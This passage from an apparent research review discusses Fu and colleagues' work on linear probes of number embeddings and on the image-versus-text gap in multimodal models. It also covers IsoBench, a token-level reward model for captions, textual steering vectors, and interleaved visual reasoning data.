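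A table of word counts can't do arithmetic, so a spike on its own proves little. The stricter test is a *linear probe*, a simple linear classifier trained on a model's internal values to see what it can read from them. Here the probe tries to read n mod T, the remainder when n is divided by T, from the embedding of n. Fu and colleagues score it with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

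which is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect probe.

#### Why a spike isn't enough

Their Theorem 1 separates the two tests. They write each number as n = r + mT, where r is the remainder and m counts how many full blocks of T come before n, and give it the one-dimensional embedding

e(n) = Ar + Bm

When T = 10, A = 5 and B = 0.03, the numbers from 0 to 999 that end in 7 have values between 35 and 38, and those that end in 8 have values between 40 and 43. A linear probe can perfectly separate the ten groups of numbers, grouped by last digit. When B = 31 instead, 47 has the value 159, which falls between the values of 50 (155) and 51 (160). The groups are now mixed, and the best linear probe is correct about 11% of the time.

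The power at period 10 is the same in both cases. It depends only on how far apart the groups' averages are, and increasing B shifts all ten averages by the same amount.

When B = 50 in this example, e(n) is 5n, a straight line. The power at period 10 is unchanged, but it no longer stands out from the neighbouring frequencies, so a plot would show no spike. The theorem is about power at a period, so the case against trusting visible spikes also needs evidence from real networks.

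The theorem's other half, that no linear probe can beat guessing if the power at period T and its harmonics is zero, is slightly too strong. If the numbers 0 to 5 have the values −1, 1, −1, 1, 2 and −2, the values for the even and odd numbers both average zero, so there is no power at period 2. Yet a cut at zero classifies four of the six numbers correctly. Zero power does imply that the groups have identical averages. The error doesn't affect the main point, that a probe can fail even when periodic power is strong.

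#### What makes the remainders readable

A trained LSTM, the older sequential network from the regression experiments, is a real example. Fu and colleagues trained models of around 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its probe stayed near chance for every T. The variation in its embeddings within each group of numbers hid the differences between groups. Adding residual connections, which pass a layer's input directly to its output, raised the LSTM's mod-10 κ to 39%, compared with 85.4% for the transformer (about 87% accuracy).

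They then kept the transformer fixed and damaged its training data in different ways. All the versions below kept their spikes:

| Training data | Mod-10 κ |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4% |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77.2% |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| At most 2 numbers visible together | 53.0% |
| Only 1 number visible at a time | 45.0% |
| Text cut into windows of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
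| Numbers swapped with those from other documents | 28.8% |
| Each number replaced by a random draw with the same frequencies | near 0% |

The swapped version keeps realistic sequences of numbers but breaks their connection to the surrounding words. Its low score suggests that much of the useful structure comes from which words appear near which numbers. The model also gains from seeing several numbers together. The clearest result is in the last row, where frequencies alone produced the spikes but nothing the probe could use.

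The training method mattered less. The transformer's κ fell to 72.1% when it was trained with AdamW, a standard optimiser, instead of the newer Muon. Mamba-2, which isn't a transformer, did slightly better with AdamW (80.1%) than with Muon (76.7%).

#### Learning from sums alone

Models trained only on addition can also learn to represent remainders in a form that probes can read, depending on how the tokenizer splits the numbers. When Fu and colleagues trained models on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, probes for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 were near-perfect with every optimiser they used. In models trained on three-digit numbers, the probes stayed near chance. Only one of the two AdamW runs eventually learned to add new pairs.

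The tokenizer splits long numbers into blocks of three digits. To add 1,700 and 2,600, the model has to add 700 and 600 in the last block, write 300 and carry 1. Every block of the answer is therefore a sum mod 1000, which encourages the model to learn features that wrap around. In the three-digit task, every sum is at most 999 and fits in one token, so no sum wraps around. A control experiment on six-digit addition supports this explanation. A tokenizer with three-digit blocks led to readable remainders, and one that made most numbers single tokens did not.

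This also explains the result for the model trained from scratch in the 2024 paper. The sums never exceeded 520 and each fit in a single token, so training on them did not push the network to develop periodic features.

Readable remainders seem to help a model learn arithmetic later. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned two of their language-trained models on six- and nine-digit addition, the one trained on the original text learned markedly faster than the one trained on text with randomly replaced numbers. The comparison is rough because random replacement also removes everything else the text could teach about numbers.

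### What still supports the 2024 account

*Convergent Evolution*, which shares four of its five authors with the 2024 paper, cites that paper as an example of work that inferred modular structure from spectra, and calls this inference unreliable. The criticism applies much more to some of the 2024 paper's claims than to others.

The evidence for the division of labour in GPT-2 XL comes from the filtering experiments as well as from spectra. Removing components changed the answers in the predicted ways, which a spike that merely reflected word counts would not explain. GPT-2 XL also passes the newer test, in which Fu and colleagues probed the embeddings of eight pre-trained models. Its mod-10 κ was 99.4%, and the other seven models scored at least as high.

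The claim that pre-trained models in general have useful Fourier features in their embeddings was originally based on spectra. The new probes support it for those eight models, which range from 124 million to 671 billion parameters. But a probe can only show that the information is present, and a model may not use it.

The evidence that GPT-J and Phi-2 add with Fourier features is still limited to spectra and error patterns. Zhou and colleagues ran their filters only on the fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, and neither GPT-J nor Phi-2 is among the eight models probed in the later paper. For GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, whose internal values weren't available, the only evidence is the error pattern, and the 2024 paper presents the idea only as a hypothesis.

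## Why models handle images and text unequally

A multimodal model can solve a problem written as text but fail the same problem drawn as a picture. Most of Fu's work on images starts from this claim, which Fu also discussed in a talk at Stanford in May 2025, "Closing the Modality Gap". *IsoBench* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap by giving models each problem in several forms that were meant to contain the same information. Fu, Ruohao Guo, Ghazal Khalighinejad and Ollie Liu were equal first authors, and the paper appeared at COLM, a conference on language modelling.

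### One problem in several forms

IsoBench has 1,887 problems. Each comes as one image and at least one text version, with nearly the same instructions.

| Subject | Tasks | Text versions | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Even or odd functions, convex or concave functions, counting breakpoints | Formula, code | 896 |
| Chess | Who won, best first move in a puzzle | Two notations for the board, list of moves | 457 |
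| Graph algorithms | Connectivity, maximum flow, whether two graphs have the same structure | Table of links, short story | 384 |
| Science | Physics and chemistry questions | Written description of the figure | 150 |

One of the mathematics problems is whether this function is even, odd or neither:

f(x) = (7x⁶ − 3x⁵ + x² − 21.76) / (2x⁶ + 4x⁴ + 3x² + 11.34)

An even function has the same value at x and −x, so the left half of its plot mirrors the right half. For an odd function, the two values differ only in sign. Given the formula, GPT-4 replaced x with −x, found that only the x⁵ term changed sign, and correctly answered "neither". Given the plot, it described a mirror symmetry that isn't there and answered "even". The function is about 1.55 at x = 2 and 2.44 at x = −2, though Fu and colleagues consider this asymmetry subtle.

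Averaged over the four subjects, all three commercial multimodal models did much better with text:

| Model | Text | Image | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 72.0% | 43.3% | 28.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 68.9% | 50.2% | 18.7 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 55.6% | 40.7% | 14.9 |

The text column uses the best text version in each subject, which favours text. Using the worst version instead shrinks the gaps to about 24, 11 and 6 points, but text still scores higher. However, the paper's text score for science seems to mistakenly include only physics, and adding chemistry would widen the gap by about two points for Gemini and one for GPT-4 Turbo.

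### Whether the forms are equally hard

Fu and colleagues call two forms equivalent if each can be converted into the other without loss. Equivalent forms hold the same information, but one can still be much harder to use. The team chose mathematics tasks that people find trivial to solve by eye but need some training to solve from a formula. They also removed by hand any plots that didn't clearly show the relevant property. The picture should therefore be the easier form for people, which makes the models' results more surprising.

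For a model, though, the text often states information that it would have to work out from the image. The formula of a broken line lists each straight piece separately, so a model can count the breakpoints, where the slope changes, by counting the pieces and subtracting one. GPT-4 Turbo scored 96.1% on this task from code and 5.9% from plots. One chemistry question shows green particles in two solutions and asks which is more concentrated, and its text version states that each solution has three. An author wrote these descriptions by hand because GPT-4's drafts had included extra reasoning, but even a careful description gives the model the count.

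In chess, the forms aren't really equivalent. The list of moves shows who moved last, and therefore who won if the game ended in checkmate, but a picture of the final board doesn't show the moves. GPT-4 Turbo identified the winner 85.7% of the time from the moves and 54.3% from the picture. It scored 50.4% from the two text versions that describe only the board. This difference doesn't explain the overall gap between images and text, which is larger for all three models when chess is left out.

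GPT-4 Turbo also distinguished convex from concave functions more accurately when given the plot (74.8%) than when given the formula (65.6%). IsoBench counts only the final answer, and a correct answer from text doesn't always reflect good reasoning. In a sample answer that the paper presents as correctly reasoned, Claude 3 misclassified the convex term −1.73 log(x) as concave but still reached the right conclusion about the whole function.

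### The gap in newer models

The IsoBench scores are out of date, since all three models date from early 2024 or before. Newer studies still find a gap, and some address the problem of unequal difficulty.

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *SEAM*, tested 21 models in four domains that have standard notations in both text and pictures. The models frequently did worse with pictures than with text, and the same model often answered the two versions of a problem differently. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaced individual words in a question with matching images. Accuracy fell by 13.5 points with one image and by around 20 with more. The loss was smaller for models that reason at length before answering. To check whether longer inputs were the cause, the team restored the original words and added blank white images of the same size. They also tried pictures of the replaced words themselves and concluded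 that neither factor explains the gap.

The simplest way to keep difficulty equal is to turn the same text into an image. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (November 2026) did this with the written problems of MATH-500, a mathematics test, and every model did worse on the images. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) found a similar loss when models read text as images, but on natural images of documents the difference was much smaller, and models sometimes did better than with plain text. The gap therefore depends a lot on the kind of image. Because these studies use different problems, they can't be used to measure how much the original IsoBench gap has shrunk.

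### Misreading the picture or failing to use it

A model that fails on an image may have misread it, or may have read it correctly but reasoned badly. Fu and colleagues tested two prompting methods that help separate these cases. In *IsoScratchPad*, the model first describes the image in text and then solves the problem using only that description. In *IsoCombination*, the model receives the image and all the text versions together.

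| Task and model | Image | IsoScratchPad | IsoCombination | Best text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum flow, GPT-4 Turbo | 36.7% | 52.3% | 65.6% | 56.3% |
| Maximum flow, Claude 3 Opus | 12.5% | 22.7% | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| Connectivity, GPT-4 Turbo | 75.8% | 82.0% | 83.6% | 95.1% |
| Physics, Gemini 1.0 Pro | 61.3% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 69.3% |

Maximum flow is the most that can pass between two points of a network whose links have limited capacity. On this task, IsoScratchPad recovered about 16 of the 20 points that GPT-4 Turbo lost on images. GPT-4 Turbo could evidently read most of the graphs but didn't make full use of them when it answered directly. Claude recovered only 10 of the 61 points it lost, so its descriptions were probably wrong or incomplete. Fu and colleagues read through the answers and found that models had trouble counting items and comparing numbers in pictures. In a question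 about magnets, Claude's description gave the distance between them but left out their sizes, which also affect the force.

IsoScratchPad beat the plain image in all twelve combinations of task and model tested, though sometimes by a single problem. IsoCombination often did better still, but it needs a text version, so it doesn't help someone who has only the image. It can also lower scores. On the connectivity task, GPT-4 Turbo scored 11.5 points lower with all the representations together than with the story alone.

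Fu and colleagues suggest several causes. Vision components are bad at counting, and the usual way of converting an image into tokens may keep only its coarse features. The language model may also have seen too little data in the less common formats. They also noticed that answers about images were shorter and sometimes skipped the reasoning even when the prompt asked for it.

In *Compose and Fuse*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) attribute the gap mostly to how models combine their inputs. They gave four open models simple facts, such as "Bob is curious", as text, speech or a small diagram, plus written rules such as "Curious people are purple". The models recognized the facts reliably but did worse when they had to recognize and reason in one step. Splitting the two steps, much as IsoScratchPad does, restored performance. On IsoBench, adding the image to the text gave little or no benefit.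 Their conclusion that perception isn't the main barrier is convincing for the simple diagrams in their first test. It is less convincing for a crowded graph, where Claude seems to have had trouble reading the graph itself.

*Reading, Not Thinking* proposes a remedy consistent with the short answers Fu and colleagues saw. Training the model on its own reasoning from the text version of a problem, paired with the image, closed the gap without changing the architecture.

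### Marking the wrong words in a description

Models also make mistakes when describing pictures, such as mentioning a fork when the person in the photo is using chopsticks. A reward model, a network that scores another model's output, usually gives one score to a whole description. That score doesn't show where the mistake is, and it may favour long answers whatever their content. In *TLDR* (2025), a paper from Fu's time at Meta, Fu, Xiao and colleagues trained a reward model that scores every token.

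Training it required descriptions with known errors, which they made as follows:

1. They collected over 120,000 images with detailed descriptions. For many of the images, a language model had combined short questions and answers into one description.
2. A text-only model, Llama 3.1 70B, changed a small part of each description to introduce one of eight kinds of error. These included swapped positions, wrong colours, wrong counts and misread signs.
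3. Another prompted model checked that the new version wasn't a paraphrase and contained the intended kind of error.
4. A comparison of the two versions showed which tokens had changed, and these became the "bad" tokens.

The model that wrote the errors was not given the images, so it could not pass on visual mistakes of its own. But errors generated by a language model without the images may differ from the mistakes models make when processing them.

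The better of two versions labelled 98.9% of tokens correctly, but a high score was easy to get because over 95% of tokens were fine. Its average precision at finding the bad tokens, a stricter measure, was 45.7 out of 100. It judged whole descriptions only slightly more accurately than an ordinary reward model trained on the same data (88.2% compared with 86.7%). It had the most trouble catching errors about spatial relationships.

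The reward model's main advantage is helping to fix mistakes. It flagged 25 of 800 captions by GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model. When the prompt pointed out the suspicious tokens, GPT-4V revised 21 of them, and human judges found 12 improved, 7 about equal and 2 worse. Without this help, GPT-4V revised 15, of which 2 improved. Across GPT-4V and two other models, token-level guidance improved 27 of 60 flagged captions, compared with 8 without it. The numbers are small, but the difference is large and people did the judging. The test doesn't cover mistakes that the reward model didn't flag.

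The guidance also sped up human annotators, who took 33 seconds on average to fix a caption with it and 111 without it. Only three annotators took part, they timed themselves, and the comparison covered speed rather than quality.

Fu and colleagues also relied on the reward model for other results in the paper, including a ranking of ten models by how often they invent details. The ranking closely matched the models' scores on MMMU, a separate test of visual reasoning. This is some evidence that the ranking is meaningful, although the match could also arise because stronger models tend to do better on most tests.

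A more doubtful use was to judge models that had gone through this training. The training also changes the underlying vision model, so the team restored its original output layer and tested it as an ordinary model. With a quarter of the weight change applied, the share of tokens judged to be invented fell from 4.44% to 0.17% for PaliGemma, a small Google model. But the judge was trained on the same labels as PaliGemma, so it could easily have missed errors they shared. Gains on outside tests were smaller and less consistent. PaliGemma's counting score rose from 69.2% to 71.7% and Llama's from 55.0% to 67.5%, but Llama got slightly worse at identifying chess winners in IsoBench. With the full weight change, PaliGemma's counting score fell to 12.5%.

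### Steering vision with text

Developers build many multimodal models by adding an image component to a text-only model. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether concepts from the original text model could improve the multimodal version without retraining. Fu was one of four equal first authors on the 2025 preprint.

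They started with a small set of sentences in which one word expresses a concept such as position or number. In a sentence like "the cup is left of the plate", that word would be "left". They then extracted a steering vector from the text model in three ways:

- *Mean shift* takes the average internal value at the marked words and subtracts the average at other words in the same sentences.
- *Linear probing* fits a probe to tell the two groups of words apart, and uses the direction that separates them best.
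- *Sparse autoencoders*, which *Resa* also used, supply the features that are most active on the marked words. OpenAI's o3-mini discards those that seem unrelated to the concept, and the method averages the rest.

The method then adds the vector v, scaled by a strength α, to the multimodal model's internal value h at a token: h′ = h + αv. In a first demonstration, Gan and colleagues gave a model a yellow-orange image and added the text model's direction for "red" at the image tokens. As α increased, the model's answer for the colour changed to orange and then to red.

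To test this in practice, they chose the best layer and strength using 500 to 600 questions from the visual benchmark CV-Bench, then measured accuracy on 150 others. Mean shift raised PaliGemma2-3B's accuracy on spatial relationships from 76.0% to 83.3%, or 11 more correct answers. The largest gain in counting was 3.3 points, or five more correct answers. Adding a request for better spatial reasoning to the prompt lowered the score for two of the three models.

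The same settings also worked on five other data sets, though the team used a few examples from each to decide whether to steer the text tokens, the image tokens or both. Mean shift improved accuracy by 7.6 points on average, but only by about 4.5 points without CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes. On CLEVR, the counting score of the model Idefics3 rose from 59.8% to 94.0%. On a harder version of CLEVR, Idefics3 gained only 2 points, and on one set of photographs all three methods made PaliGemma2-3B slightly worse.

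These scores are based on fixed correct answers, so they don't depend on any model's judgment. o3-mini only helped choose features for one of the methods, and that method didn't have the best average.

*Text Steers Vision*, a LessWrong post about the work, takes the gains as a sign that text and vision share some representations inside the model. The colour demonstration supports this. The gains on CV-Bench are weaker evidence, because PaliGemma2-3B improved most from steering only the text tokens. Mean-shift steering of only the image tokens slightly lowered the spatial score of the larger PaliGemma2-10B. The vectors may help the model use the question or its existing reading of the image, rather than perceive the image more accurately. The method also works only for models built on a text-only model.

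### Training models to draw while they reason

People often sketch a diagram to solve a problem, but most multimodal models reason only in text. To train them to use pictures as well, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Zebra-CoT*, assembled 182,384 worked solutions that alternate between text and images. Fu was one of the equal first authors. The data cover four areas, divided into 18 kinds of task:

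- science, including geometry, physics, chemistry and graph problems
- two-dimensional puzzles, such as jigsaws and finding details in a photo
- three-dimensional tasks, such as planning a robot's movements
- logic and games, including mazes and chess

The 10,000 graph problems are a direct response to IsoBench. A solution can include up to 19 images that show an algorithm step by step.

Some solutions come from existing teaching material and competitions, and programs generated others from templates. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 then filled in or improved the written reasoning. The general filter removed solutions with missing or duplicate image references, but it wouldn't catch a fluent explanation that is wrong, so the data may contain the models' mistakes.

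After training on this collection, Anole-7B, an open model that can produce both text and images, solved 24 of 142 held-out problems, up from 6. On seven outside tests, it gained an average of 4.9 points. The largest gain was on a visual logic test, from 8.5% to 21.8%, and gains on the other six averaged about 3.5 points. Li and colleagues compared the trained model with the original Anole, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the drawings and how much from practice on so many worked solutions. A stronger model, Bagel-7B, learned to produce pictures as it reasoned, but the evidence is a set of examples without scores.

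### Using image readers to train an image generator

*DreamSync* (2023) covers the reverse case, where a model turns text into a picture. Two models that read images score the generator's pictures, one on how well they match the prompt and the other on how good they look. The generator then trains on the pictures they select. Jiao Sun, Fu and Yushi Hu were equal first authors of the paper, which NAACL, another language processing conference, published in 2025.

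This makes the training depend on models that, as IsoBench showed, can be poor at counting or reading details. The team therefore also asked people to rate the results. By their ratings, the accuracy of SDXL, a widely used image generator, also rose, from 70.9% to 74.3%. The gain is modest, and selection is limited to images the generator already produces. For the prompt "the eye of the planet Jupiter", SDXL drew a human eye. Each round of training added more of Jupiter's features, but the picture never fully matched the prompt.
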